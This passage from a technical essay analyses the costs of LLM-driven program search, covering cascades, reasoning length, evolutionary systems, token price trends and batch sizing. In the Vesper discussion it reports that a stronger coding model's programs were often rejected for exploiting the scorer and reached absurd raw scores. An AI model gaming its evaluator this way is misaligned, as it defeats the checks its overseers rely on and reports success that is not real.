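Both prices are realistic. *AgenticEvolve* lists three fast models that charge 15 cents per million tokens read and 47 to 60 cents per million written, so one cent covers an attempt that reads 10,000 tokens and writes 14,000. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) describes an AlphaEvolve run that tested about 6,400 programs and cost roughly $5,400 at the list prices of Gemini 3.5 Flash, or 84 cents per program. Each program took about 86,000 written tokens, including reasoning and repairs, and written tokens made up more than 90% of the bill.

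The formula assumes the checker makes no mistakes. If it accepts 1% of wrong attempts, a third of the weak model's accepted answers are wrong, compared with fewer than 1% of the strong model's. A user who would pay much more to avoid a wrong answer should add the cost of these errors to the weak model's price.

### When the weak model can't solve the problem

If each attempt costs one cent and checking is free, the weak model loses its advantage once its *p* falls below 0.6%. At 0.01% a success costs $100, and at zero no amount of spending will produce one. The Pythia models that failed every programming-contest problem made 10,000 attempts at each. That many failures on one problem imply, with 95% confidence, a *p* below 0.03%, so a success would cost at least $33 even at one cent per attempt.

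Users seldom know in advance which problems the weak model can't solve. Suppose it succeeds 4% of the time on half the problems and never on the other half, so that its average is again 2%, while the strong model succeeds 60% of the time on all of them. If checks are free, using only the strong model costs an average of $1.67 per problem, while trying the weak model up to 43 times before switching to the strong one costs about $1.30. Each failure makes it more likely that the problem is one the weak model can't solve, and after 43 failures its chance of succeeding on the next attempt is below 0.6%. If each check cost ten cents, it would be better to use the strong model from the start.

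Engineers call this arrangement a cascade. A router instead estimates a question's difficulty and sends it to a single model, which avoids failed attempts by smaller models, but a wrong estimate sends the question to the wrong model. Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic (2026), in *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems*, tested eight models on 100 GSM8K word problems. A model with three billion parameters, small enough to run on one ordinary graphics card, solved 78% of them, while the rest needed models that cost up to 100 times as much per question. If a checker could recognise the right answers, a cascade at that price ratio would cost 23% as much as sending every question to the expensive model. Gravara and colleagues also built systems that combined several such patterns, which cut costs by up to 71% and came within 2.5 to 4 percentage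 points of a single large model's accuracy.

### Longer reasoning or more samples

The same choice arises within one model, because most recent models can reason for a short or a long time before they answer. Every attempt has a fixed cost for reading the prompt and checking the result, plus a cost that grows with the length of the reasoning. The table uses invented success rates and a price of one cent per thousand reasoning tokens.

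| Reasoning tokens | Chance of success | Cost per success if the fixed cost is 1 cent | If the fixed cost is 10 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 40 cents | $2.20 |
| 2,000 | 12% | 25 cents | $1.00 |
| 4,000 | 18% | 28 cents | 78 cents |
| 8,000 | 28% | 32 cents | 64 cents |
| 16,000 | 32% | 53 cents | 81 cents |

More reasoning is worthwhile as long as it raises the chance of success by a larger percentage than it raises the total cost of an attempt. Short attempts are best when the fixed cost of each one is small, while longer reasoning makes sense when each attempt requires an expensive check or a long prompt.

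Because evolutionary searches have long prompts, reasoning made up only 5% to 24% of the tokens in an evolutionary proposal in the logs of Oved and colleagues, compared with 24% to 47% in an independent sample. Doubling the reasoning would therefore increase a proposal's tokens by at most a quarter, so a smaller improvement would be enough to justify it.

Researchers first studied this question with models that did little reasoning of their own. In their review of earlier work, Xu and colleagues cite two 2024 studies. Snell and colleagues looked at how to divide a budget between parallel samples and successive revisions, and Olausson and colleagues found that models repairing their own code did not always beat new samples at the same budget. Xu and colleagues' own comparison, with a 2026 model, favoured short chains of revisions.

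*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) reports the most direct test with reasoning models. Its system, Vesper, replaces the single model call in an evolutionary search with a coding agent that reads the project, runs its program, studies the errors and tries again before submitting. The researchers compared Vesper with OpenEvolve on the 26-circle packing task and gave each search 40 million tokens.

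| Search | Model | Programs | Tokens per program | Cost | Best packing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | gpt-5.2-codex | 1,510 | 26,500 | $245 | 2.541 |
| OpenEvolve | gpt-5.1-codex-mini | 1,487 | 26,900 | $27 | 2.481 |
| Vesper | gpt-5.2-codex | 452 | 89,600 | $391 | 2.636 |
| Vesper | gpt-5.1-codex-mini | 110 | 369,600 | $42 | 2.636 |

With either model, fewer, more careful programs scored clearly better. OpenEvolve's best score with the stronger model was 2.54142, which matches the score of the plain grid with one small circle in a gap to five decimal places, so after 1,510 programs it had probably not improved on that obvious layout.

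Vesper's tokens cost more, so Ishibashi and colleagues also ran OpenEvolve with the same amount of money as Vesper. It produced 4,239 programs and stopped at 2.502. The price per token implies that this run used the ordinary gpt-5.2, so the two systems differed in model as well as method.

The data from Ishibashi and colleagues support a narrower claim than their conclusion that more reasoning per program is a better use of tokens than more programs. Across the eight versions of Vesper they tested, tokens per program ranged from 54,000 to 465,000. The version with the most tokens per program had the lowest score, and the version with the fewest tied for the highest. The difference between Vesper and OpenEvolve probably came from the Vesper agent's ability to run and fix its program before submitting it, which OpenEvolve's single calls lack. The study also covers only one task, with two runs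 per version.

Its comparison of models resembles the choice between weak and strong models above. The stronger model costs about nine times as much per token, but on this task it reached AlphaEvolve's level for about $38, nearly the same as the cheaper model, which needed its full $42 budget.

The stronger model also needed closer checking. A second agent reviewed each program and rejected 8% to 17% of those from gpt-5.2-codex for exploiting the scorer, but none from the smaller model. Without the review, the stronger model's highest raw score was over ten billion, on a task where the best known total is below 2.64. A strong model can therefore have a higher *v* as well as a higher *c*.

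Other evidence on careful agents is mixed. *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?* (2026) compares agents with evolutionary systems that use the same DeepSeek model. The evolutionary system OpenEvolve did better on flow-shop scheduling, where every job passes through the same machines and the order matters, with an average gap of 0.91% against 1.08% for the agent. The agent did better on a set of industrial tasks.

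### Does it help to work like a scientist?

An agent can also use its tokens for planning. In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) built an agent that must write down a hypothesis, predict a score, change the program, test it and explain any difference from the prediction before it starts again. The program's task was to find the short DNA patterns that particular proteins bind to. The resulting program scored 0.842, against 0.803 for STREME, a standard tool, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It also ran 11 times as fast.

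Smith contrasts the 2,100 agent calls behind this result with the two million programs that FunSearch generated for one admissible-set problem. The counts differ about a thousandfold, but the costs differ by a few-fold at most. Smith's search cost a few hundred dollars and the FunSearch run $800 to $1,400. The counts aren't directly comparable, mainly because a call uses far more tokens than a program. Smith's calls used 106,000 tokens each on average, for a total of 229 million, while a FunSearch program is one short function. At 150 tokens each, two million programs would come to 300 million written tokens. The tasks also differ, as do the models, which are more than two years apart.

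Smith later ran a better comparison with the same model, GLM-4.7, on the same benchmark of 15 proteins. Smith registered the design in advance, removed parts of the procedure one at a time and ran each version ten times for 15 steps. The comparison was with starting a fresh agent 15 times and keeping the best program.

| Method | Average best score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full scientific procedure | 0.803 | 111 million |
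| Best of 15 fresh attempts | 0.846 | about 15 million |
| Task, test interface, starting program and last attempt only | 0.891 | 0.25 to 0.75 million per step |

The full procedure did worse than blind sampling and cost more than seven times as much. The agent used most of its tokens to reread its own notes. The actual score fell within its predicted range only 32% to 61% of the time, and its predictions didn't improve with practice. Seven of the ten versions failed to beat fresh attempts from one of the two pools Smith used for comparison.

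The winning version was plain refinement with almost nothing in the prompt, and each step costs less than a fresh attempt. Its lead disappeared on a larger benchmark of 53 proteins, where the best program from the full procedure scored 0.877, the best fresh attempt 0.876 and the best from the minimal version 0.874. Each score is the highest of many programs, so the differences mean nothing. Smith concludes that such agents mostly sample what training has already put into the model. That is a lot to infer from one task and one mid-range model, but the experiment shows that a long, orderly procedure can cost a great deal without improving the result.

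### Mixing cheap and expensive models

A search can use more than one model. In *Relay, Don't Route*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) first looked at when a strong model is worth its higher price. They ran ShinkaEvolve 60 times for 100 generations, half with Qwen-3.5-Flash and half with Qwen-3.5-Plus. Plus costs four times as much per input token and six times as much per output token. More than three quarters of the total improvement came in the first 20 generations, when the cheaper model achieved 82% to 101% of the strong model's gain, depending on the task.

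The RelayEvolve system therefore starts with the cheap model. It runs several searches in short blocks, and a bandit rule decides whether to extend one or start another. When new blocks stop adding good or different programs, the system selects a small, varied set and gives it to the strong model as a starting population. The best results came from reserving 85% of the money for the strong model. At these prices, the other 15% still buys nearly as many attempts with the cheap model as the 85% buys with the strong one.

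| Average score at the full budget | Cheap model only | Strong model only | RelayEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing, square | 2.321 | 2.445 | 2.536 |
| Circle packing, rectangle | 2.265 | 2.347 | 2.362 |
| Transaction scheduling | 3,874 | 3,722 | 3,943 |
| PRISM (request scheduling) | 26.244 | 26.104 | 26.248 |

RelayEvolve had the highest average in 11 of 12 combinations of task and budget, and reversing the order, with the strong model first, did much worse. But each average comes from only three runs. The best average for packing in a square is also slightly below the 2.541 of a plain grid, so all the methods were far from the point where a strong model's refinements matter most. The cheap model was limited to 200 generations, and a full run cost less than half as much as the strong model's, so it is unknown how well it would have done with the same budget.

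*LEVI* (Tanveer, 2026) instead mixes small and large models throughout the run. About 90% of the edits go to a small model such as Qwen3-30B, which makes one targeted change to one program. At fixed intervals, and whenever progress stalls, a larger model reads good programs from several families and writes a new one that belongs to none of them. LEVI's MAP-Elites archive discards the small model's near-copies, so they do little harm.

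LEVI beat the best published results of five other evolutionary systems on six of seven systems tasks. It spent $4.50 on most tasks, compared with $15 to $30 for the published runs. Two of the six wins, on Cloudcast and transaction scheduling, need an audit before anyone relies on them, because Oved and colleagues found that the evaluators for those tasks accept faulty programs. Tanveer's controlled test is more convincing. With the same small model, 750 evaluations and three runs each, LEVI finished ahead of OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and GEPA on both tasks in the test.

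The large model mattered on only some tasks. On the project page for *LEVI*, Tanveer compares the full system with a version that has no large model. On a load-balancing task, the full system scored 63.9 and the version without the large model scored 57.2, because the small model never found some families of solutions. On transaction scheduling, the version without the large model scored higher, 67.4 to 64.7. That difference may be due to chance, since the full system scored 68.3 on the same task in another of Tanveer's tests.

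Luo and colleagues also tested LEVI's division of labour inside ShinkaEvolve. At the full budget, it did worse than the cheap model alone on three of four tasks. That version lacked LEVI's own archive, which Tanveer considers essential to making a small model useful.

A model's price and reputation are imperfect guides to how well it improves programs. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the same evolutionary loop with 15 models on eight tasks, including route planning, bin packing and prompt writing. A model's score without any search only partly predicted its final score. How often a run set a new best explained about twice as much of the variation in final scores, although this is partly true by definition, since a run that improves often will usually end high. The better models made small, reliable improvements to the current program, while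 the weaker ones switched between very different ideas. Mistral-24B, a mid-sized model, was among the best for its price. The models date from 2023 to 2025, so the ranking is out of date, but a user can repeat the test, since the whole study cost about $500.

The same team replaced part of each generation with programs from a model that was worse at refining. On route planning and bin packing, results got steadily worse as the weaker model's share grew. The two studies use the weaker model at different times, which may explain why this result seems to contradict RelayEvolve. RelayEvolve uses it only early, when progress is easy, whereas the mixing experiment kept using it in place of the better refiner for some programs until the end.

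Among models of similar type, the choice of model may matter less than the total computation. Xing and colleagues report in the abstract of *Compute Allocation in Evolutionary Search* that the ranking of their five small open models largely disappears when they plot scores against computation used. For the same computation, a smaller model that makes more calls gets about as far as a larger one that makes fewer. The finding allows for exceptions such as Llama-3.1-8B on the Heilbronn problem, where the model had almost no valid answers to build on.

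### Charging each step for what it costs

Searches that choose between models or lines of attack usually reward whichever has raised the score the most, and ignore what the gain cost. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Aware LLM Discovery via Cost-Calibrated Frontier Utility*, prove how badly this can go. Suppose a search can work on any of *K* groups of programs, and every step adds the same amount to the score. One group costs *c* per step and the others cost κ times as much. A controller that never looks at cost can't tell which group is the cheap one. In the worst case, with a large budget, it achieves at most a share

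$$\frac{1}{K} + \frac{1}{\kappa}$$

of the possible gain. With ten groups and a tenfold difference in cost, that is 20%. A controller that tries each group once and then picks the one with the most gain per dollar comes close to 100%.

Their own controller, CostAda, divides the credit for each gain by

$$d = 1 + \lambda \log(1+\tilde{c})$$

where $\tilde{c}$ is the cost of the step relative to a typical one and λ rises towards 1 as the budget runs out. The logarithm makes the penalty mild. Late in a search, a step at the typical price earns about 1.7 times as much credit as one that achieves the same gain at six times the price. Dividing by the cost itself would make the ratio six, but one expensive call could then put the search off a promising direction.

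On eight benchmarks with two models, GLM-5 and GPT-5.4, CostAda had the best final score in all 16 combinations. In 13 of them, it matched the strongest competing method's full-budget score with at most half the budget. The budget covers model calls but not the cost of running the programs.

Asking for several programs in one reply also lowers the cost of each attempt, because the programs share the cost of a single prompt. *TurboEvolve* (2026) reports that the extra programs are mostly redundant while a search is progressing and help chiefly when it has stalled. The system therefore adjusts the number of programs per reply for each island according to that island's recent progress.

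### Time as a cost

Independent attempts can run side by side, so a user can buy speed with money. If the user starts *m* attempts at once, checks them all, and starts another *m* if every one fails, the expected number of attempts and the expected wait are

$$\frac{m}{1-(1-p)^m} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\tau}{1-(1-p)^m}$$

where τ is the time one attempt takes. Suppose the weak model from the first example takes a minute per attempt and the strong one 20 minutes, with free and instant checks.

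| Model | Attempts at once | Cost per success | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1 | $0.50 | 50 minutes |
| Weak | 10 | $0.55 | 5.5 minutes |
| Weak | 50 | $0.79 | 1.6 minutes |
| Weak | 150 | $1.58 | 1.1 minutes |
| Strong | 1 | $1.67 | 33 minutes |
| Strong | 3 | $3.21 | 21 minutes |

Running ten attempts at once with the weak model cuts the wait to about a ninth and costs only five cents more. Spending more can't get the strong model's answer in under 20 minutes, because a model has to write its reasoning one token after another. At 100 tokens a second, 120,000 tokens of reasoning take 20 minutes however many computers are free.

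If somebody is waiting and their time is worth $30 an hour, the wait soon costs more than the model. Counting both, batches of 50 attempts by the weak model cost about $1.57 per success. The strong model costs about $18 per success making one attempt at a time and $14 making three at once. A search that runs overnight has no waiting cost.

Cascades are cheap on average but slow on hard problems, because the strong model starts only after the weak one has failed. Starting both at once removes the delay but means paying for the strong model even when the weak one would have been enough.

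Searches that build on earlier attempts lie in between. Ishibashi and colleagues gave each agent its own copy of the project so that four could work in parallel. Their slowest search took 20 hours instead of an estimated 70, and the speed-up ranged from 3.2 to 3.9 times across all versions. Smith's hypothesis-led agent could not divide its work this way because each step depended on the result of the last, and its final search took ten days. Smith expects a new subject to take about two weeks.

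Parallel attempts also need enough machines to test them. Tanveer notes that moving work to small models can require more evaluations, which is worthwhile when a test takes seconds but not when it takes hours. If one machine takes an hour per test, testing 50 simultaneous attempts from the weak model takes about two days, while the strong model needs fewer than two tests on average to succeed.

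## What falling prices change

The examples so far have used fixed prices, but the price of a model's work is falling so fast that a sensible budget can be out of date within a year. Cheaper attempts justify larger batches and make it worth trying problems where the chance of success used to be too low. The size of these effects depends on how fast prices have fallen, and published estimates range from less than twofold to 900-fold a year.

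### How fast prices fall

The highest figures come from an early estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. It compared the token prices of models that reached the same benchmark score and found that prices fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the score. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), that estimate is weak evidence today because it does not account for reasoning models, which write far more tokens per answer.

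*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises a newer Epoch AI study that measures the cost of whole answers instead. The researchers tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games over three years. It fell 13-fold a year on average. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, a model from OpenAI's o3 series scored 75% in January 2025 for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents. The cost falls fastest when a score is first reached, at about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to about 4.7-fold two years later.

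Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by archived list prices, and kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. Including every model almost halved the rate of decline. They also found that running the newest and strongest models became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because those models are larger and reason for longer.

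Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built something closer to an official price index by combining 21,024 list prices with a capability scale based on benchmark scores. For a model of constant capability, the price per token fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, or between 29% and 59% depending on the statistical method. Almost all of the decline came from better models arriving at similar prices, since the list price of any one model fell only about 7% a year. The index was flat from January to July 2026, just before the largest price cuts of the year.

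| Price measured | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest way to reach a fixed score on five benchmarks | Three years to 2026 | 13-fold |
| Running a benchmark at a fixed score with the best-value models | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
| A token from a typical model of fixed capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.4- to 2.4-fold |
| A token from one particular model | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.07-fold |

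Zhu's rates are lower partly because they cover the whole market, while the two benchmark studies track the cheapest way to reach a given score. But even the price of the cheapest token from a model in the top quarter of Zhu's scale fell only about 2.3-fold a year, so the number of tokens per answer must matter too, and that number can rise or fall. Reaching 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, took 43 million written tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. The cost fell only threefold, which implies that each token had become nearly three times as expensive. An index of token prices would therefore have risen, even though the score had become cheaper to reach.

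More often, answers have grown longer. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) attributes a median of 94.7% of a run's cost to the reasoning that precedes the answer. If tokens halve in price while a model writes three times as many, each attempt costs 50% more. Zhu's paper originally included a result on the price per completed task, which Zhu has since withdrawn. Zhu had applied token counts from a single measurement in summer 2026 to every earlier month, and the margins of error are wide enough that the price could have risen or fallen.

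*Razavi-Bench* (Zhang, Toomey and Jang, 2026), a small benchmark of 50 questions on analog circuits, shows how two of these trends can coexist. The study ran each question three times on 73 models. In June 2026, the cheapest model that could score 90% cost $79.33 for the 150 answers. In November another model did it for $4.77, a 17-fold fall in five months, because less expensive models could now answer questions that only expensive ones could answer before. Yet the typical cost of a fully correct answer to any single question rose, because answers lengthened faster than tokens became cheaper.

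Studies that track the price of reaching a fixed score are the most relevant to someone buying attempts, because they hold the chance of success steady and count every token. Their figures apply only to users who keep switching models. They may also overstate the fall in price on unfamiliar work, since small models trained on the answers of larger ones tend to do unusually well on benchmarks.

### The price cuts of 2026

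*OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) lists the price changes between June and September. The table gives dollars per million tokens, and the middle figure is the discounted rate for cached parts of a prompt.

| Model line | Early summer: read / cached / written | Late September: read / cached / written |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Luna (small) | 1 / 0.10 / 6 | 0.10 / 0.01 / 0.50 |
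| OpenAI Sol | 5 / 0.50 / 30 | 2 / 0.10 / 10 |
| Anthropic Opus | 5 / 0.50 / 25 | 4 / 0.20 / 20 |
| Anthropic Fable (largest) | 10 / 1 / 50 | 10 / 0.25 / 50 |

The small model became 10 to 12 times cheaper, while the largest model's prices fell only for cached text. The cuts in the cached price matter most for refinement and for agents that reread a long history at every step. They narrow the price gap between building on earlier attempts and starting afresh, as long as the start of the prompt stays the same.

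The prices customers actually pay also fell. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reports that by October, a measure of what American firms pay OpenAI and Anthropic, tracked by the spending-management company Ramp, was 48% below its February peak. A wider index from the data company Silicon Data fell from $2.07 per million tokens in late May to under $1. Some of this decline comes from customers changing models. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the strongest models' share of use fell from about 53% in early August to 45% by September.

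Spending has grown more slowly than use. Among Ramp's customers, token spending stayed flat in August and September while token use kept rising. Woolf cites figures from Vercel, whose service passes developers' requests to many models. Total spending there still rose, although the cost per token had dropped to 43% of its April level. Both sets of figures can be right because they cover different customers.

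Meanwhile, Phillips (2026) reported in November, in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, that the price of renting the chips that run the models has risen. Part of the fall in token prices may therefore come from sellers cutting their margins in a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. A user planning a search for next year can't count on another 13-fold fall.

### How many attempts to buy

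Suppose a user has to order a whole batch of attempts at once, and one success is worth *V* however many others succeed. With *n* attempts, the expected profit is

$$V\left(1-(1-p)^n\right) - n(c+v)$$

One more attempt matters only if the first *n* all fail, so it adds $p(1-p)^n V$ on average. The user should enlarge the batch until that gain has fallen to the price of an attempt and its check, *c* + *v*. Setting the two equal and solving for *n* gives the best size:

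$$n = \frac{\ln\left(\dfrac{c+v}{pV}\right)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

In this example, solving the problem is worth $100 and each attempt has a 2% chance of success. The table shows the best batch when an attempt costs ten cents and after the price falls 13-fold to 0.77 cents.

| Cost of a check | Cost of an attempt | Best batch | Total spending | Chance of a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 cents | 148 | $14.83 | 95% |
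| Nothing | 0.77 cents | 275 | $2.12 | 99.6% |
| 10 cents | 10 cents | 114 | $22.79 | 90% |
| 10 cents | 0.77 cents | 145 | $15.57 | 95% |

When the price falls 13-fold, the best batch size less than doubles. Together, the original 148 attempts already had a 95% chance of success, so extra attempts could add at most five percentage points. Total spending drops by 86% if checking is free, but only by about a third if each check costs ten cents, because most of the money is then spent on checks.

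With graded scores, the best number of attempts rises much more as prices fall, because a better answer is always possible. Suppose that quality follows a bell curve, each standard deviation of quality is worth $10, and scoring is accurate and free. At ten cents an attempt, the best number is about 40, because another attempt would raise the expected best quality by less than 0.01 standard deviations, or ten cents. After the 13-fold price fall, the best number is about 400. Total spending falls only from about $4 to $3, and the best answer is worth about $8 more on average. If scoring cost ten cents per attempt, the best number would rise only from 22 to about 38.

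In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Economics of Parallel Research and Development Efforts* (1961), the economist Richard Nelson studied when a sponsor should pay for several competing designs for one job, knowing that it would use only one. Estimates made at the start of a project are unreliable, but early development work improves them. Carrying several designs through the early stage can therefore repay its cost, because the sponsor chooses with better information. More designs are worthwhile when they differ a lot, when the sponsor learns a lot from the early stage and when that stage is cheap. Best-of-*n* with a good evaluator fits the last two conditions closely, because each attempt is cheap and the test reveals its quality almost at once. But if the attempts are nearly identical, there is little to choose between, and a lower price doesn't help.

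### Which problems become worth trying

An attempt pays for itself if *pV* is larger than *c* + *v*, so the lowest chance of success worth paying for is

$$p_{\min} = \frac{c+v}{V}$$

This threshold falls in proportion to the total cost of making and checking an attempt. For a problem worth $100, with attempts at ten cents each and free checks, the threshold is a success rate of one in 1,000. After the 13-fold fall in the price of attempts, it is one in 13,000. If each check costs ten cents, the same fall lowers the threshold only from one in 500 to about one in 930.

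The effect on a collection of problems can be large. Imagine 600 problems worth $100 each, with 100 where *p* is between 10% and 100%, 100 where it is between 1% and 10%, and so on down to one in a million. Suppose the user knows each *p*, orders the best batch of attempts for every problem worth trying, and checks the results for free.

| | Attempts at 10 cents | Attempts at 0.77 cents |
|---|---|---|
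| Problems worth trying | 300 | 411 |
| Problems solved | about 257 | about 368 |
| Total spending | about $4,300 | about $4,300 |
| Spending per solved problem | about $17 | about $12 |

Total spending hardly changes. The user spends the savings from easier problems on large batches of attempts at harder ones, so the average price of a solution falls by only about 30% although attempts have become 13 times cheaper. Spending stays nearly flat because the problems are spread evenly over the bands. If the harder bands held more problems than the easier ones, total spending would rise as prices fell. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in the 19th century that using coal more efficiently would increase demand for it. If the harder bands held fewer problems, spending would fall. The flat spending in Ramp's figures is compatible with this kind of balance,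 though customers also switched to cheaper models for work they were already doing.

When each check costs ten cents, the number of problems worth trying rises only from 270 to 297. Total spending is again about the same, but the share spent on tokens falls from half to about 7%.

Few organisations publish both the successes and the failures of such a campaign. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports both for 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised and that were still open in August 2026. Five models made one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt, and had to supply a proof or disproof in Lean, which a computer can check. GPT-6 Astra settled two conjectures and the other four models settled none. Astra's attempts cost roughly $20,000 in total, or about $10,000 per success. At that rate, an attempt is worth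 its cost only if settling a conjecture is worth more than $10,000. After a 13-fold fall in price, the threshold would be about $770.

The average hides very large differences between conjectures. Adamczewski and Bloom later let Astra try most of them again, with varying budgets. Of the two conjectures settled earlier, it settled one in all six attempts, at an average of about $160, and the other in all four, at about $210. It also settled three more, each in only some of its attempts. Its 172 attempts on another 56 conjectures all failed, which suggests that its average chance of success per attempt on that group was below 2%. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, so the three extra solutions cost more than $65,000 each. Someone who knew in advance which two conjectures were easiest could have settled those two for a few hundred dollars.

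The cost of a solution should include the failed attempts. *OEIS Open* (2026) reports a similar campaign on 492 less prominent conjectures from an encyclopedia of number sequences, with a limit of $50 per conjecture. Three models settled between 22% and 30% of them, at an average of $6 to $10 per settled conjecture. Those averages appear to count only the successful runs. If every failed run had used its full $50, the cost would have been about $125 to $190 per solution. The lower range is roughly what a solution costs once the model is on the right track, and the higher range is how much to budget for each solution.

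### Trying the best prospects first

Checking each attempt before paying for the next costs less than ordering a batch, but it takes longer. In the $100 example with free checks, buying attempts one at a time until one succeeds costs $5 on average, compared with $14.83 for the best batch.

When the options differ, the order matters. Martin Weitzman solved this problem in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979). He imagined a row of closed boxes, each with a known cost of opening and a known range of possible prizes. The searcher opens boxes one at a time and keeps the single best prize. Weitzman's rule gives each box a reservation value *z*, the size of a prize already in hand that would make opening the box just break even. If *X* is the box's prize and *k* its cost, then *z* solves

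$$k = E\left[\max(X-z,\;0)\right]$$

The searcher opens the box with the highest *z* first and stops once the best prize so far is worth more than the *z* of every box still closed.

For a pass/fail attempt, the prize is *V* with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, so the equation becomes *k* = *p*(*V* − *z*). With *k* equal to *c* + *v*,

$$z = V - \frac{c+v}{p}$$

*z* is the value of a success minus the cost per success from the previous section. The box is worth opening only if *z* is positive, the same threshold as before. Among problems of equal value, the one with the lowest cost per success comes first.

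The rule often favours long shots. Suppose a careful attempt costs $5 and always gives a usable answer, worth $50 or $60 with equal odds. A wild attempt costs $1 and has a 1 in 20 chance of giving an answer worth $100, and otherwise gives nothing. The careful attempt is worth $55 on average and the wild one $5, but their reservation values are $50 and $80, so the searcher tries the wild one first. This makes sense because a failure costs only $1 and a success ends the search. If the price of the wild attempt falls 13-fold, its reservation value rises to about $98.

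Anthropic's search for security flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, used a rough version of this idea. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model first rated each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain a flaw, then worked down the list from the top. About 1,000 runs cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have picked that run in advance, so the real cost of finding the flaw includes the other runs. Anthropic later scanned more than 1,000 projects, and the model reported 23,019 possible flaws. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) states that human experts had by then assessed 1,752 of those the model rated most serious and confirmed 90.6% as genuine. Progress is now limited by how quickly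 flaws can be checked and repaired, rather than how quickly they can be found.

Weitzman's rule assumes that the searcher knows the odds and that opening one box gives no information about the others. Repeated attempts at one conjecture violate the second condition, because each failure suggests that the conjecture is hard. This is a reason to spread early attempts over many targets and return only to those that show some progress. The Erdős campaign settled two conjectures with its first $20,000 and three more with the next $200,000.

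When prices fall quickly, a user can also save money by waiting. If the cost of settling an Erdős conjecture fell 13-fold in a year, waiting would save about $9,200 of the $10,000. Waiting makes sense if a year's delay costs less than that. It is a poor choice if somebody else might publish first or if a flaw in running software could do harm in the meantime.

### Cheap tokens or better models

Many people expect cheap tokens to favour brute force, with a small model making thousands of attempts. The best evidence for this comes from problems with an exact checker. *Eureka* (2026) describes a system built on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an inexpensive model with downloadable weights. The system writes a proof, reads the checker's response and tries again. It proved 670 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection from an American university competition, for 17 cents per problem, including every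 failed attempt. For most other systems that solved at least 99%, the reported costs were between $3.52 and $74.

The price cuts of 2026 also widened the price gap between small and larger models. In June, OpenAI's Sol cost five times as much per token as Luna, and by late September it cost 20 times as much. If both models use the same number of tokens and checking is free, Sol now costs less per success only when it succeeds more than 20 times as often as Luna, which is impossible on any problem that Luna solves more than 5% of the time.

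But strong models get cheaper too, and they benefit more when all model prices fall by the same factor and the cost of a check stays fixed. In the previous section's example with one-cent checks, a success cost $1.00 with the weak model and $1.68 with the strong one. If both models become 13 times cheaper and a check still costs a cent, a success costs 54 cents with the weak model and 14 cents with the strong one. The break-even price of a check also falls 13-fold, from 2.4 cents to about 0.2 cents.

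Price trends at different levels of ability support the same conclusion. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of answering GPQA Diamond questions fell 31-fold a year among the highest-scoring models and only 1.7-fold among the lowest. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written. Less than four weeks later, it released GPT-6.1 Sol at a fifth of those prices, with performance that Woolf judges comparable. A user who had committed to a small model because Astra was too expensive would have had to reconsider within a month.

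Some problems are also beyond a weaker model at any price. In the Erdős campaign, the four models other than Astra failed in all their 272 attempts combined. One of the hardest questions in *Razavi-Bench* shows a component that looks like a familiar one but has a different function. Claude Fable 5 confused the two in all three trials, so a fourth trial would probably have failed too, while the top-scoring model made no errors on such look-alikes. The gap was smaller in *OEIS Open*, where the cheaper Gemini 3.5 Flash and the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 cost nearly the same per successful run ($9 and $10), but Opus settled 30% of the conjectures and Flash 22%.

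A fall in token prices therefore doesn't settle the choice between the two approaches, which depends on the ratio of the models' prices, the ratio of their success rates and the cost of a check. Most of the problems that become affordable to solve as tokens get cheaper have a very low *p*, and a stronger model often has its largest advantage on such problems.

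## The cost of running, checking and reviewing attempts

The formulas so far used a single price, *v*, for checking an attempt, but up to four different costs go into it. A computer may have to run the candidate, a laboratory may have to test it, and a person may have to read it. If a wrong attempt passes anyway, somebody also has to bear the damage. In symbols,

$$v = v_{\text{run}} + v_{\text{lab}} + v_{\text{read}} + f(1-p)H$$

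where *p* is the chance that an attempt is right, *f* the chance that a wrong one passes, and *H* the cost of a false pass.

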